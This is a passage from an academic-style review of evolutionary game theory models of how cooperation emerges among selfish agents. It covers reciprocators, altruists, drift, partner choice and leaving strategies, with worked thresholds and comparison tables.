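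In a population of selfish agents, no one cooperates first, so reciprocators behave exactly like the rest. Selection therefore neither favours nor opposes a willingness to return cooperation, which spreads or disappears by chance. Whether it eventually becomes beneficial depends on who happens to cooperate first. André illustrates this with a population that uses tit-for-tat, where no one defects first and the response to defection is never used. If the rare defectors defect forever, tit-for-tat does better than unconditional cooperation. If they defect only once and then reciprocate, unconditional cooperation does better because it avoids needless retaliation. By the same logic, an altruist that tolerates any amount of cheating gives its partners less reason to reciprocate than a cooperator that returns only to those who repaid it.

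André also objects to models that sort agents into fixed types. If an agent who cooperated once is by assumption a reciprocator or an altruist, others can predict its next move from its past, and going back to it makes sense. Without that assumption, many more strategies are as neutral among selfish agents as reciprocation is. For example, an agent could answer the first cooperative move with cooperation, so that the visitor remembers it as a cooperator and returns, and then defect on every later visit. It would earn 1 instead of 0.75 from each of an altruist's return visits. If drift produced such agents along with reciprocators, the first altruists would do much worse. Where agents may leave their partners, one that defects and leaves is also neutral among selfish agents, since it only exchanges one defector for another.

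Chavalarias anticipated part of this objection in 2002, when he argued that reasonable assumptions about what agents prefer leave few strategies beyond his three. That is true of agents who respond only to the present move, but not of agents with a memory. His agents have a memory, although they use it only to choose partners and to recognize whom they can cheat.

André's own solution is to let the gains from cooperation vary over time and between partners. People then cooperate when it suits them and stop when it doesn't, so their behaviour reveals their current situation and gives others a reason to respond. Responses to cooperation and defection are therefore in regular use, and reciprocity does not have to begin as a silent trait.

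### Population crashes

In 1997 Michael Doebeli, Alexander Blarer and Martin Ackermann studied drift in a population of varying size. The results of a repeated prisoner's dilemma affected the population's growth, and they asked whether tit-for-tat could invade defectors. Tit-for-tat is not neutral there because it loses by cooperating in the first round, so selection eliminates the first few users in a large, stable population. It could invade when the population rose sharply for a short time, crashed and then stayed small for a long time. Drift is strong in a small population, and it could make tit-for-tat common enough for its users to profit from meeting each other.

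A population crash speeds up the drift of a strictly neutral reciprocator without changing its odds of spreading. If a random 50 of 1,000 agents survive a crash, a single reciprocator has a 1 in 20 chance of being among them, and if it is, its share jumps from 0.1% to 2%. Without the crash, its line would have reached 2% with the same probability, but only after about ten generations. The crash saves more time when the line drifts to a larger share. Successful drift from a single reciprocator to a third of the population takes about nine generations among 50 agents and 189 among 1,000.

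When reciprocators are slightly worse off than selfish agents, a population crash improves their odds of spreading, because a 1% disadvantage that would hold them back in a large population has little effect among 50 agents. Chavalarias named the effect of a changing population size as an open problem.

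## When reciprocators can sustain cooperation without altruists

Reciprocators that drift past the entry threshold may keep spreading before any altruist appears. If they reach the cooperation threshold, everyone does better by cooperating first with strangers, and cooperation can start without altruists.

### The first mover's choice

A first mover who meets a stranger expects (γ + δ)r from cooperating and γ + (1 − γ)p from defecting. Without the assumption that r = 1 − p, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if

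δ > p/r + (1 − p − r)γ/r

With r = 1 − p the last term disappears, and the condition becomes δ > p/(1 − p).

| p | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation threshold | 11% | 25% | 33% | 43% | 67% | 82% |

The share of altruists does not affect whether the first mover gains by cooperating, because only reciprocators respond to its choice. Altruists cooperate and selfish agents defect in either case. Cooperating lowers the first mover's payoff by p, whatever its partner does, and with probability δ it meets a reciprocator whose cooperation in return adds 1 − p. More altruists raise the first mover's expected payoff, but by the same amount whether it cooperates or defects.

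Altruists can raise the share of reciprocators needed to sustain cooperation. A first mover gains 1 − r by cheating an altruist and p by defecting against a selfish agent. Chavalarias assumed in 2005 that r + p does not exceed 1, so the first gain is at least as large as the second. For example, with p = 0.25 and r = 0.6, the threshold is 42% without altruists and 47% when altruists make up a fifth of the population. Altruists would lower the threshold only if r + p were above 1.

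### Above the threshold

Chavalarias wrote in 2008 that reciprocators can sustain themselves above the threshold even though they then cooperate first, but he did not publish the payoffs behind this. The appendix of the 2005 version has formulas for this region, but with the share of altruists set to zero, the formulas give both selfish agents and reciprocators 2p, as if nobody cooperated. The following new calculation applies the model's rules to a population of selfish agents and reciprocators just above the threshold, with r = 1 − p.

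Everyone now cooperates first with strangers, including selfish agents. The first mover adds reciprocators, who cooperate in return, to its address book, but not selfish agents, who cheat. When reciprocators and selfish agents move first, they both return to the reciprocators they know and cooperate with them, so they earn the same in that role.

Their incomes from answering differ in two ways. When a stranger comes by chance and cooperates, a selfish agent earns 1 and a reciprocator only r, a difference of p. On the other hand, only reciprocators get return visits. Let k = (1 − e)P(δ) be the chance that an agent spends its first move on a contact. Each agent then receives 1 − k chance visits per period, and each reciprocator receives another k/δ return visits. Reciprocators earn more than selfish agents if

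kr/δ > (1 − k)p

At the threshold, where δ = p/(1 − p), this becomes

k > p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

At p = 0.25, agents must spend at least 10% of their first moves on contacts. With e = 0.7 and lives of 100 periods, they spend 29%. The table gives the payoffs per period, rounded to two decimals, for that case and for e = 1, where address books are useless.

| Source of income | Reciprocator, e = 0.7 | Selfish agent, e = 0.7 | Reciprocator, e = 1 | Selfish agent, e = 1 |
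|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first, to a contact | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving first, to a stranger | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Answering agents who come back | 0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answering agents who come by chance | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Total | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Just below the threshold, both types earn 0.50. Just above it, everyone's income more than doubles, and reciprocators earn 0.48 more than the other type. Selection then replaces drift, and a line of reciprocators that has reached a third of the population will almost certainly keep growing.

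Without partner choice, crossing the threshold also makes everyone better off, but selfish agents gain more than reciprocators. Selection then pushes reciprocators back below the threshold, first movers stop cooperating, and selection again favors neither type. Drift may carry reciprocators over the threshold many times without starting lasting cooperation.

Reciprocators need more return visits as their share of the population grows, because the same number of visits is spread over more of them. When nearly everyone is a reciprocator, agents must use more than a share p of their first moves on contacts.

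| p | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first moves needed at the threshold | 1% | 6% | 10% | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| Share needed near 100% reciprocators | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 45% |

Altruists facing selfish agents on their own needed a share of 2p, twice the highest requirement here. In the range between the table's two rows, reciprocators gain at first and then stop. At e = 0.8 and p = 0.3, their share grows from the threshold of 43% to about 57% and stays there, alongside a minority of selfish agents who survive on chance visits.

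Popularity is also safer for reciprocators than for altruists, because everyone who returns to a reciprocator cooperates, while most of an altruist's returning visitors are cheats. Each participant losing p per interaction raised the altruists' entry threshold from 1.6% to 34% at e = 0.7 and p = 0.25. With the same loss, reciprocators at the cooperation threshold would need 14% of first moves to go to contacts instead of 10%, and they would still gain until they made up about 84% of the population.

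Length of life doesn't affect the cooperation threshold, because the choice to cooperate concerns a single meeting. It affects only return visits. If agents live for ten periods instead of 100, about a fifth of their first moves are still contacts at e = 0.7, twice what reciprocators need at p = 0.25.

The calculation leaves out testing, in which a selfish agent defects once against a new contact to see whether it is an altruist. Chavalarias calculated that testing is worthwhile in almost the whole region above the threshold, but by his formula this requires about 13 altruists for every 100 reciprocators at e = 0.7 and p = 0.25, or four at e = 0.3 and p = 0.3. Without altruists, a test just lowers the selfish agent's payoff by 1 − 2p. If selfish agents tested anyway, as they do in the published algorithm, the reciprocators' lead at the threshold would shrink from 0.48 to about 0.36, because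 the tests also deprive reciprocators of cooperative visits.

### What the threshold leaves out

The cooperation threshold is high partly because the first mover considers only the present meeting. A stranger who turns out to be a reciprocator also becomes a contact, which is worth far more than one good meeting. Chavalarias counted future visits to contacts when he calculated whether a test is worthwhile, but not when he calculated how agents treat strangers.

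Counting them for strangers as well changes the result a great deal. Take an agent with an empty book in a population without altruists. If it cooperates with a reciprocator, it earns r now. Later it earns r instead of p on each return visit, for as long as both agents live. The expected number of those visits is (1 − e)θ²/(1 − θ²), which is about 15 at e = 0.7 and θ = 0.99. Cooperating then pays if

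δ > p / [r + (r − p)(1 − e)θ²/(1 − θ²)]

| | e = 0.3, p = 0.3 | e = 0.7, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation threshold, present meeting only | 43% | 33% |
| Cooperation threshold, counting return visits | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Entry threshold for altruists, counting deaths of contacts | 1.5% | 3.0% |

If selfish agents and reciprocators looked ahead, they would start cooperating with strangers at almost the same share of reciprocators that allows altruists to invade. The drift to cooperation would be about as short without altruists as with them. In Chavalarias's scenario, then, altruists cooperate with strangers by disposition, as the other agents would for gain if they considered the future.

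This weakens the case that altruists are necessary, but it also makes the definition of a selfish agent harder to defend. An agent that looked ahead would also want to answer cooperation with cooperation, since that would bring visitors back. The model rules this out by definition, because its selfish agents always defect when answering. One can likewise defend short-sighted first moves as part of the type, but then the high threshold follows from a definition and is weak evidence about agents who plan.

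The threshold also depends on every agent knowing what share of the population each type makes up. Because they all know this, all first movers switch from defection to cooperation at the same moment. Chavalarias thought it more realistic for agents to learn the shares from experience, but could not tell whether this would help or harm cooperation. Below the threshold it would probably help, because some agents would overestimate the number of reciprocators and cooperate too early. This would favour reciprocators in the same way as opening moves made by mistake.

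### Fixed pairs

The repeated game between fixed partners has a similar threshold. In a version where cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b, two players who defect earn nothing. With a chance w of another round, a pair plays 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Using payoffs of the kind tabulated in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, two tit-for-tat players each earn (b − c)/(1 − w) over the whole game. A tit-for-tat player who meets a constant defector loses c in the first round, and the defector gains b. If x is the share of tit-for-tat players, they earn more than constant defectors when

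x(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − x)c > xb

which simplifies to

x > c(1 − w) / [w(b − c)]

For b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.8, an average of five rounds, the share is 12.5%. It falls to 5.6% at w = 0.9 and rises to 50% at w = 0.5.

Chavalarias's game at p = 0.25 has the same three-to-one ratio of benefit to cost, but its threshold is 33%. Tit-for-tat's threshold is lower at w = 0.8 because a player who risks the first round can benefit from several later rounds. The two thresholds are equal at w = 0.6, when a pair plays two and a half rounds on average. They are also nearly equal once first movers in the address-book model take return visits into account. With e = 0, p = 0.25 and lives of 100 periods, the threshold for these first movers is about 1%, the same as for tit-for-tat in a repeated game that continues as long as both partners live.

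The two cases differ more below the threshold, where Chavalarias's reciprocators can become more common by drift, whereas tit-for-tat players lose c for each defector they meet and so have to spread against selection.

### The one-third rule

In a finite population, tit-for-tat can still spread by chance until it is common enough to have an advantage over defection. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, by Martin Nowak, Akira Sasaki, Christine Taylor and Drew Fudenberg (2004), gives a simple criterion for when selection helps it on balance. In their model, one agent at a time reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen agent. Payoffs from the game make up only a small part of fitness. In a large population of N agents, a single tit-for-tat player among defectors takes over with a probability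 above 1/N, its chance without selection, if the share it must pass to gain an advantage is below one third.

The number one third comes from how long a new lineage spends at each share of the population. When selection is weak, a lineage that starts from one mutant spends time at share x roughly in proportion to 1/x, because most lineages die out while still small. Selection changes the lineage's share only when an agent of one type replaces an agent of the other, which happens with probability proportional to x(1 − x). Multiplying the two gives 1 − x, the weight of the payoffs at share x in determining the lineage's fate. The average of x under these weights is one third. Tit-for-tat's payoff advantage over defection rises linearly with x, so its early losses and later gains cancel out exactly when the advantage is zero at x = 1/3.

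For b = 3 and c = 1, selection therefore favours the takeover if w is above 0.6. With the standard payoffs of 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated, Nowak and colleagues found that a large population needs more than three rounds on average. A population of four needs more than 6.75 and one of three more than 10.5, because in such small populations a player who helps its partner also helps a main competitor. Very large populations are also unfavourable if the strength of selection stays fixed, since selection then removes nearly every rare tit-for-tat player, so cooperation starts most easily in populations of intermediate size.

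According to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), the rule holds in several other models of reproduction as long as selection is weak and fitness depends linearly on payoffs. The paper also discusses cases where the rule fails.

Selection may favour reciprocators while only slightly improving their odds of taking over. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) modelled 100 players in an infinitely repeated game where 1% of moves went wrong. With fairly weak selection, a single tit-for-tat player among constant defectors took over with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. Because the first round hardly counts in such a game, a lone tit-for-tat player earns as much as the defectors around it, and two are enough to have an advantage.

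Reciprocators that can find past partners again are more likely to take over if they benefit from repeat interactions. At p = 0.25, the descendants of a single reciprocator drift to a third of the population with probability 3/N, and selection then spreads them through the rest. At e = 0.7, a single reciprocator is about three times as likely to take over as a neutral mutant.

### Passing help on

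All these thresholds exist because a reciprocator repays the partner who cooperated with it. *Downstream reciprocators* instead help people who have a good reputation, and *upstream reciprocators* help a third person after someone has helped them, which is often called paying it forward. According to *The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity* (2023), evolutionary game theory predicts that selection can favour downstream reciprocity but not upstream reciprocity on its own.

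Dubey and Chakraborty (2026) show why with a simple model in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*. A helper loses c and the other player gains b. At any time, a fraction h of the upstream reciprocators feel grateful and help whomever they meet. If upstream reciprocators make up a share x of the population and defectors the rest, an upstream reciprocator earns xbh − ch on average and a defector earns xbh. Both receive the same help because helpers don't distinguish between them. Upstream reciprocators earn ch less than defectors at every x, so there is no threshold above which they would win.

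Their simulations placed agents on networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours, with b = 1 and c = 0.1. In Chavalarias's terms this is a mild dilemma, with a cooperation threshold of 10%. The outcome depended on how often agents were reset to feeling grateful and having a good reputation. Defectors dominated when every agent was reset in each generation. When only newcomers started in that state, upstream reciprocators survived in large numbers, and they outnumbered the defectors in a population of 150 where everyone had three neighbours.

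Most of these survivors hardly cooperated, however. Once a defector had refused to help them, they stayed ungrateful for a long time and refused to help others. Large or well-connected populations had almost no cooperation, even though many members were reciprocators by type. Like Chavalarias's reciprocators below the threshold, these reciprocators survived by behaving like defectors.

Downstream reciprocators raised the level of cooperation under all three updating rules that Dubey and Chakraborty tried. In the simple model, downstream reciprocators help agents with a good reputation and refuse defectors, which gives upstream reciprocators an advantage that they lack among defectors. If g is the fraction of upstream reciprocators with a good reputation, upstream reciprocators earn more than defectors once the share of downstream reciprocators exceeds ch/(bg). With h = 0.7 and g = 0.8, which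 Dubey and Chakraborty examined, this threshold is about 9%. Upstream reciprocators thus depend on another kind of reciprocator much as Chavalarias's altruists do. The help is less certain in the simulations where only newcomers started afresh, because downstream reciprocators also turned away upstream reciprocators who had become ungrateful, which reduced the share of upstream reciprocators.

Small closed circles favour paying help forward, because the help can soon return to the person who passed it on. Real social networks contain many triangles of mutual acquaintances, but Masuda (2011), in *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity*, found that these triangles do little to make universal cooperation an equilibrium.

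Agents can also combine upstream and downstream reciprocity. In *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025), such agents coexist with defectors in a game where each contribution benefits only the other members of the group. If keeping track of others lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, rare agents with other conditional strategies cannot invade this mixture.

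*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) compares three kinds of conditional agents, each in a population with constant cooperators and constant defectors, at b = 3 and c = 1. Agents who combine upstream and downstream reciprocity reach a stable mixture with the cooperators and defectors from any starting mix. Agents who also punish can settle in a mixture with a larger share of reciprocators, but only if the population starts beyond an invasion barrier. Constant cooperators gradually replace standard strong reciprocators, and defectors then take over.

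## Routes to cooperation that do without reciprocators

Every threshold so far has concerned reciprocators of some kind, but Chavalarias's theorems do not show whether cooperation needs them. Chavalarias calls his three types a minimal set, meaning that the set fails if any one of them is missing. Other sets may also work, and other kinds of cooperator may not need the same help.

In the address-book game, the third type beside altruists and selfish agents can hardly be anything but a reciprocator. A second mover sees cooperation (C) or defection (D) and answers with C or D, which allows four fixed rules. Altruists always answer C, selfish agents always answer D, reciprocators copy the first move, and contrarians do the opposite. In a selfish population every first move is D. Altruists and contrarians answer it with C and earn 0, while reciprocators and selfish agents answer with D and earn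 p. Reciprocators are therefore the only newcomers that selection does not act against. This argument assumes that agents respond only to the move they have just seen and that nobody can end a relationship.

### Defecting and leaving

*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) drops the second assumption. Pairs play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c = 1 and raises the partner's by b, and two defectors get nothing. After each round, the pair breaks up by chance with probability 1 − w, and either player may also choose to leave. Players without a partner enter a common pool, where each gets a new partner at random before the next round and learns nothing about that partner's past.

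Cooperation can then start from full defection in three steps.

1. Everyone is a constant defector, who defects in every round and never leaves. All players earn 0.
2. A *leaver* appears, who defects once and then leaves, whatever its partner did. It also earns 0 in every round, so its share rises and falls by drift.
3. When leavers have taken over, a *cautious cooperator* can enter. It defects in the first round and stays. If its partner has stayed too, it cooperates from the second round on, and it leaves if the partner then defects.

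A leaver is gone before a cautious cooperator makes its first cooperative move, so a cautious newcomer earns exactly what leavers earn against each other when it meets one. When two cautious cooperators meet, both stay and cooperate until chance separates them, and each earns w(b − 1) more per round than leavers do, which is positive for every w above 0. The proof appears in an earlier version, *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024).

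The route through suspicious tit-for-tat, by contrast, works only if w is above c/b, because otherwise the second mutant cannot recover the c it loses in the first round. This threshold is one third when b = 3 and c = 1.

"No minimum" means that the newcomer's advantage is positive, but it can be very small. For example, with two cautious cooperators among 98 leavers, b = 3 and w = 0.9, the rules imply that the cooperators spend about 9% of their rounds together, compared with 1% if partners changed every round, because they keep each other once they have met. If mutual defection is worth 1, as in the simulations, they earn about 17% more than the leavers. At w = 0.1 they earn only 0.2% more, and drift in so small a population easily outweighs that advantage.

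When w is low, leavers must also take over more completely. A cautious cooperator who meets a constant defector cooperates only in the second round, and loses 1 if the pair lasts that long. The table compares this loss with the gain from meeting another cautious cooperator, again for b = 3.

| w | Expected gain from its own kind | Expected loss to a constant defector | Bad meetings that one good meeting covers |
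|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 0.9 | 20 |

At w = 0.9, cautious cooperators can spread while many constant defectors remain, but at w = 0.1 the first few can spread only when almost no constant defectors are left in the pool.

It is also easier for cooperators to enter a population than to stay in it. Once cautious cooperators are common, a cheat can wait through the first round, defect in the second and move on to the next victim. It earns wb over an average of 1 + w rounds, while a cautious cooperator earns w(b − c) per round. The cheat does better unless w is at least c/(b − c), which is one half for b = 3. Starting each partnership with more rounds of defection lowers this limit, but never below c/b. With b = 3 and w below one third, cooperators can still enter through leavers, but no cooperative equilibrium exists.

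Graser and colleagues also measured how many selection steps simulated populations spent in full defection before a more cooperative mutant took over. The simulations used mutating strategy machines like those of García and van Veelen, with about one mutation for every 250 selection steps. With w at 0.9, populations escaped sooner on average when players could leave. Cooperation in these populations tended to collapse completely from time to time, so each run tested the escape from full defection repeatedly. The comparison does not isolate the leavers' contribution, since populations at w = 0.9 can also escape through suspicious tit-for-tat, and allowing players to leave adds many strategies besides the leaver.

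### Whether leaving counts as reciprocity

The leaver is not a reciprocator by any usual definition, since it ignores what its partner did and never returns cooperation. The cautious cooperator acts conditionally throughout, cooperating with partners who stayed, keeping those who cooperate and dropping those who defect.

Researchers disagree about whether leaving a defector counts as reciprocity. Graser and colleagues describe leaving as a form of punishment within reciprocity, but they also present partner choice as a third mechanism beside kin selection and repetition. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, count leaving defectors as a mechanism based on direct reciprocity, although they note that it involves no revenge.

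Neutral reciprocators benefit the first cooperators, so a lone altruist can prosper if enough reciprocators find it. Neutral leavers only spare the first cooperators a loss, so a lone cautious cooperator gets the same payoff as everyone else and gains an advantage only once there is a second one.

Leavers do not help an altruist. They defect against it in the first round and then leave, so it loses c every round. The later success of cautious cooperators would not help it either. As described in *Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014), cautious cooperators defect in the first round with a new partner and stay only if that partner also defected, so an altruist would lose c and then the partner. Leavers can therefore replace reciprocators in explaining how cooperation starts, but not in explaining how agents who always cooperate get into a selfish population.

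### Return visits as a signal

Chavalarias's selfish agents already behave much like leavers, because they try a new stranger every period while their address books are empty. This suggests that some cooperative newcomer could enter without a neutral type drifting in first.

Suppose a newcomer to a selfish population returns to a stranger in the period after they both defected, and defects again. Suppose it also cooperates with anyone who returns to it in this way, and treats that visitor as a friend from then on. This strategy loses almost nothing among selfish agents. Returning earns p, the same as visiting any other selfish agent. In a population of 500, a selfish visitor returns by chance in the next period only about once in 500 visits, and the newcomer then loses p by cooperating. Two such newcomers would recognize each other at the second visit and could cooperate for as long as both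 lived.

Chavalarias's rules exclude this agent, because an address book holds only partners who cooperated and second movers keep no record of their visitors. Selfish agents who learned the signal could also exploit it. But the example shows that even with address books, whether a reciprocator is needed depends on which strategies the model permits. Chavalarias himself warned of this dependence, and cites a result that no general procedure can decide whether a given strategy will invade a given population in a spatial prisoner's dilemma.

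### Altruists who walk away

In the model of Izquierdo and colleagues, agents cannot respond to defection by defecting. Each agent always cooperates or always defects. Each also has a fixed choice to stay or leave after its partner cooperates, and another after its partner defects, which makes eight strategies. The most important is out-for-tat, also tested by Hruschka and Henrich, which always cooperates but leaves partners who defect.

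The simulations had 400 agents, payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and a 5% mutation rate, with mutations equally likely to produce any of the eight strategies. Each run began with the whole population using one strategy, so four of the eight runs began in full defection. When agents lived 5 periods on average, cooperation nearly vanished in every run. With 20 periods, populations moved between high and low cooperation. With 50 periods, all eight runs reached high cooperation.

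Full defection is nevertheless stable against a few out-for-tat agents. A lone one earns 0 in every round, and the defectors earn 1. It gains only after meeting another cooperator, and then keeps that partner until one of them dies. The formulas of Izquierdo and colleagues give the share of single agents that must be out-for-tat for them to match defectors who also leave defectors. For these payoffs it is

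(1 − √(4 − 3/θ²)) / 3

where θ is the survival probability. Converting this into a share of the whole population, which also includes the couples who stay together, gives the following values.

| Average life in periods | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of out-for-tat agents needed | 23% | 9% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Mutation keeps adding out-for-tat agents faster than selection can remove them, without a neutral type spreading first, so the mutation rate determines whether a population leaves full defection. Izquierdo and colleagues calculated two critical lifetimes for a very large population. Above the lower one, cooperation persists if it is common enough, and above the higher one it develops from every starting point.

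| Mutation rate | Cooperation can persist from | Cooperation develops from any start from |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 periods | 38 periods |
| 1% | 8 periods | 182 periods |
| 0.1% | 8 periods | more than 1,000 periods |

These figures fit the break-even shares. Out-for-tat agents need 4.3% of the population to break even at 38 periods and 0.84% at 182 periods. Both shares are nearly seven times the share of newborns that mutation turns into out-for-tat agents. Mutation does not have to supply the whole amount, because out-for-tat agents who find each other have offspring of their own.

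The type of defector also matters. The table assumes defectors who leave each other. If they stay with each other instead, most of them are in lasting couples and out of the pool, so out-for-tat agents, who return to the pool after every bad meeting, find each other much sooner. With a life of 50 periods, their break-even share is then about 0.12% instead of 3.2% by the same formulas. In a population of 400, two of them would be enough. All kinds of defector earn the same while nobody cooperates, so drift decides which kind fills the population. Drift can therefore help out-for-tat agents by spreading defectors who stay with each other. Cautious cooperators benefit instead from defectors who leave each other.

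These results depend on conditional leaving. Izquierdo and colleagues note that no cooperation develops if nobody can leave, or if agents leave regardless of what their partners did. In the earlier, more complex model in *The option to leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2010), agents could also change their behaviour towards a partner they kept, which made it harder to isolate the effect of leaving.

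Zhang and colleagues reduced the model to two types, cooperators and defectors, who all leave defectors. Chance ends a partnership between two cooperators with probability ρ after each round. Full defection is always stable against a few cooperators. A lasting mixture exists beside it if

ρ < (b − c)² / (b + c)²

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation can persist only if two cooperators expect more than four rounds together. If they expect six, the model has a stable mixture with 82% cooperators, but defectors take over if cooperators start below about 18%. Without mutation, the model therefore explains how cooperation persists but not how it starts.

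The condition carries over to a two-player public goods game, in which each contribution is multiplied by r and the players share the result. *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game* gives the condition as more than (1/(r − 1))² rounds. The 2020 paper treats the two-player prisoner's dilemma as a special case with the limit just described. At r = 1.5 the limit is again four rounds, because a contributor then loses a quarter of its contribution and its partner gains three quarters.

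### Graded generosity and changing links

*The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (McNamara, Barta and colleagues, 2008) models cooperation as a matter of degree. Each agent inherits a level of generosity and a level of choosiness, which is the least generosity it will accept from a partner without leaving. Graser and colleagues single out this model as an elegant way to study leaving when agents cannot reciprocate.

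If everyone gives nothing, a choosy agent leaves every partner and gives nothing itself, so it behaves like a leaver. Choosiness is neutral in this case, as long as finding a new partner doesn't reduce fitness. It becomes advantageous when generosity varies, because an agent that drops the least generous partners ends up with better ones on average. Generous agents in turn keep their partners longer. This route doesn't need a separate type to drift in first, but it needs a steady source of variation and partnerships that last long enough for the gain from a better partner to exceed the fitness lost in searching.

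Models with changing links start with many cooperators. The example of Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak starts with about 35% cooperators and cannot begin from full defection. Chavalarias considers a model of this kind related to his own because cooperators succeed in both by having more interactions, but he objects that the other model ignores the time an agent needs to approach others.

In *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, a population of pure defectors stays that way under imitation alone. Agents can cooperate to any degree, and each moves towards the level of its neighbours, giving more weight to those who earn more. If everyone defects, nobody has a different level to move towards. The second half of the paper removes this obstacle by adding random changes of strategy.

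De Vos, Smaniotto and Elsas (2001), in *Reciprocal altruism under conditions of partner selection*, simulated agents who sometimes need help and choose whom to ask. Cheats competed with two kinds of helper, one that kept strict accounts of favours given and received and one that became committed to those who had helped it before. Both kinds help conditionally, so the model compares two forms of reciprocity rather than showing cooperation without it.

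### Choosing by reputation

Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, let agents choose whom to help by reputation. An agent's score is 1 if it helped at its last opportunity, −1 if it refused, and 0 if it has not yet had one. Helping costs 1 and gives the recipient 2. There are four strategies:

- always help;
- help anyone who has not refused;
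- help only those who have helped;
- never help.

All except the last one search for a recipient with a positive score. They give up after about as many tries as the group has members and then treat the last candidate according to their rule.

The main simulations began with equal shares of the four strategies among 10,000 agents in groups of 100. On average, 96% of moves were cooperative, compared with 52% without partner choice. Runs that began with only unconditional defectors gave practically the same result, so cooperation can evolve from full defection in this model.

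However, the model does include reciprocators, agents that help only those who have helped. Among defectors, a reciprocator never finds anyone to help, so it behaves like a defector and earns the same payoff, and its numbers can drift. When an agent that always helps appears, the reciprocator seeks it out. This is Chavalarias's two-step route with reputation in place of address books.

The numbers are even more favourable here. In a group of 100, each agent has about 50 opportunities to help per generation, so an unconditional helper gives up about 50 units of payoff. A single conditional helper can return up to 50 gifts worth 2 each, and the unconditional helper comes out ahead if it receives more than half of them. One agent of each kind in the same group may therefore be enough. With a mutation rate of 1%, each group gets about one mutant per generation, so the two kinds soon meet in one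 of the 100 groups.

### Refusing to play

Leaving can also mean staying out of the game. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a game that each pair plays only once. Each agent may first accept a commitment for a small payoff deduction, and then cooperates, defects or exits. If either exits, both get a payoff between those for mutual defection (0) and mutual cooperation (1). An agent's move can depend on whether both accepted the commitment, so there are 18 possible strategies.

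Exiting has a direct advantage over defection, so the first step needs no neutral drift. The next step resembles the entry of cautious cooperators. Among agents who exit, a lone cooperator gets the exit payoff like everyone else, and two cooperators who meet get more. But defectors can then exploit the cooperators, after which exiting has the advantage again.

Song and Han assumed that mutations are so rare that one strategy takes over or disappears before the next arises, so the long-run frequencies of strategies do not depend on the starting population. With 100 agents, the option to exit made agents more willing to accept the commitment, but as soon as the commitment had any cost, cooperation fell to nearly zero and most agents exited. Cooperation became common when an institution's reward for committing and then cooperating reached about 0.75. The successful strategies cooperated only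 when both sides had committed. Exit thus removes the barrier to cooperators entering a population of defectors, but in this game it does not protect them from defectors that arise later.

### What carries the first cooperators

The models differ in how the first cooperators get past the stage at which defectors would normally eliminate them.

| Model | Types | Start | What helps the first cooperators |
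|---|---|---|---|
| Chavalarias | Altruists, reciprocators, selfish agents | Full defection in the argument, 19% reciprocators and 1% altruists in the simulation | Neutral reciprocators |
| Roberts | Unconditional helpers, two conditional kinds, defectors | Even mix or full defection | Neutral conditional helpers, 1% mutation |
| Graser and colleagues | Any strategy a small machine can carry out | Repeated returns to full defection | Neutral leavers, or suspicious tit-for-tat |
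| Song and Han | 18 combinations of commitment and action | Start has no effect | Exit, which beats defection |
| Izquierdo and colleagues | Cooperators and defectors with four leaving rules each | Any single strategy, including full defection | Steady mutation and long lives |
| McNamara and colleagues | Graded generosity and choosiness | A population whose generosity varies | Variation among partners |
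| Zhang and colleagues | Cooperators and defectors who all leave defectors | Above about 18% cooperators at six rounds | Their own number |
| Pacheco and colleagues | Cooperators and defectors with different link rates | Above about 35% cooperators in one example | Their own number |

Only the models of Chavalarias and Roberts and the route through suspicious tit-for-tat depend on a neutral type that would return cooperation. The leavers in Graser and colleagues' model are just as neutral but do not return cooperation. The claim that reciprocators are necessary for cooperation in general is therefore too strong.

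The claim is easier to defend for agents who cooperate with everyone and never leave. Among the models that can start from full defection, rare agents of this kind gain an advantage only in Chavalarias's and Roberts's, and in both the advantage comes from a conditional type. In the simulations of Izquierdo and colleagues, cooperators who never leave a defector sustain the defectors and die out, while the altruists who succeed are those who leave.

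## Whether the resulting cooperation lasts

Altruists who have entered a selfish population can still disappear from it. In the address-book model, the outcome depends on how hard the dilemma is and how often partners are chosen at random. At e = p = 0.3, selfish agents die out. At e = 0.7 and p = 0.25, altruists, reciprocators and selfish agents continue to coexist.

### A resting point with all three types

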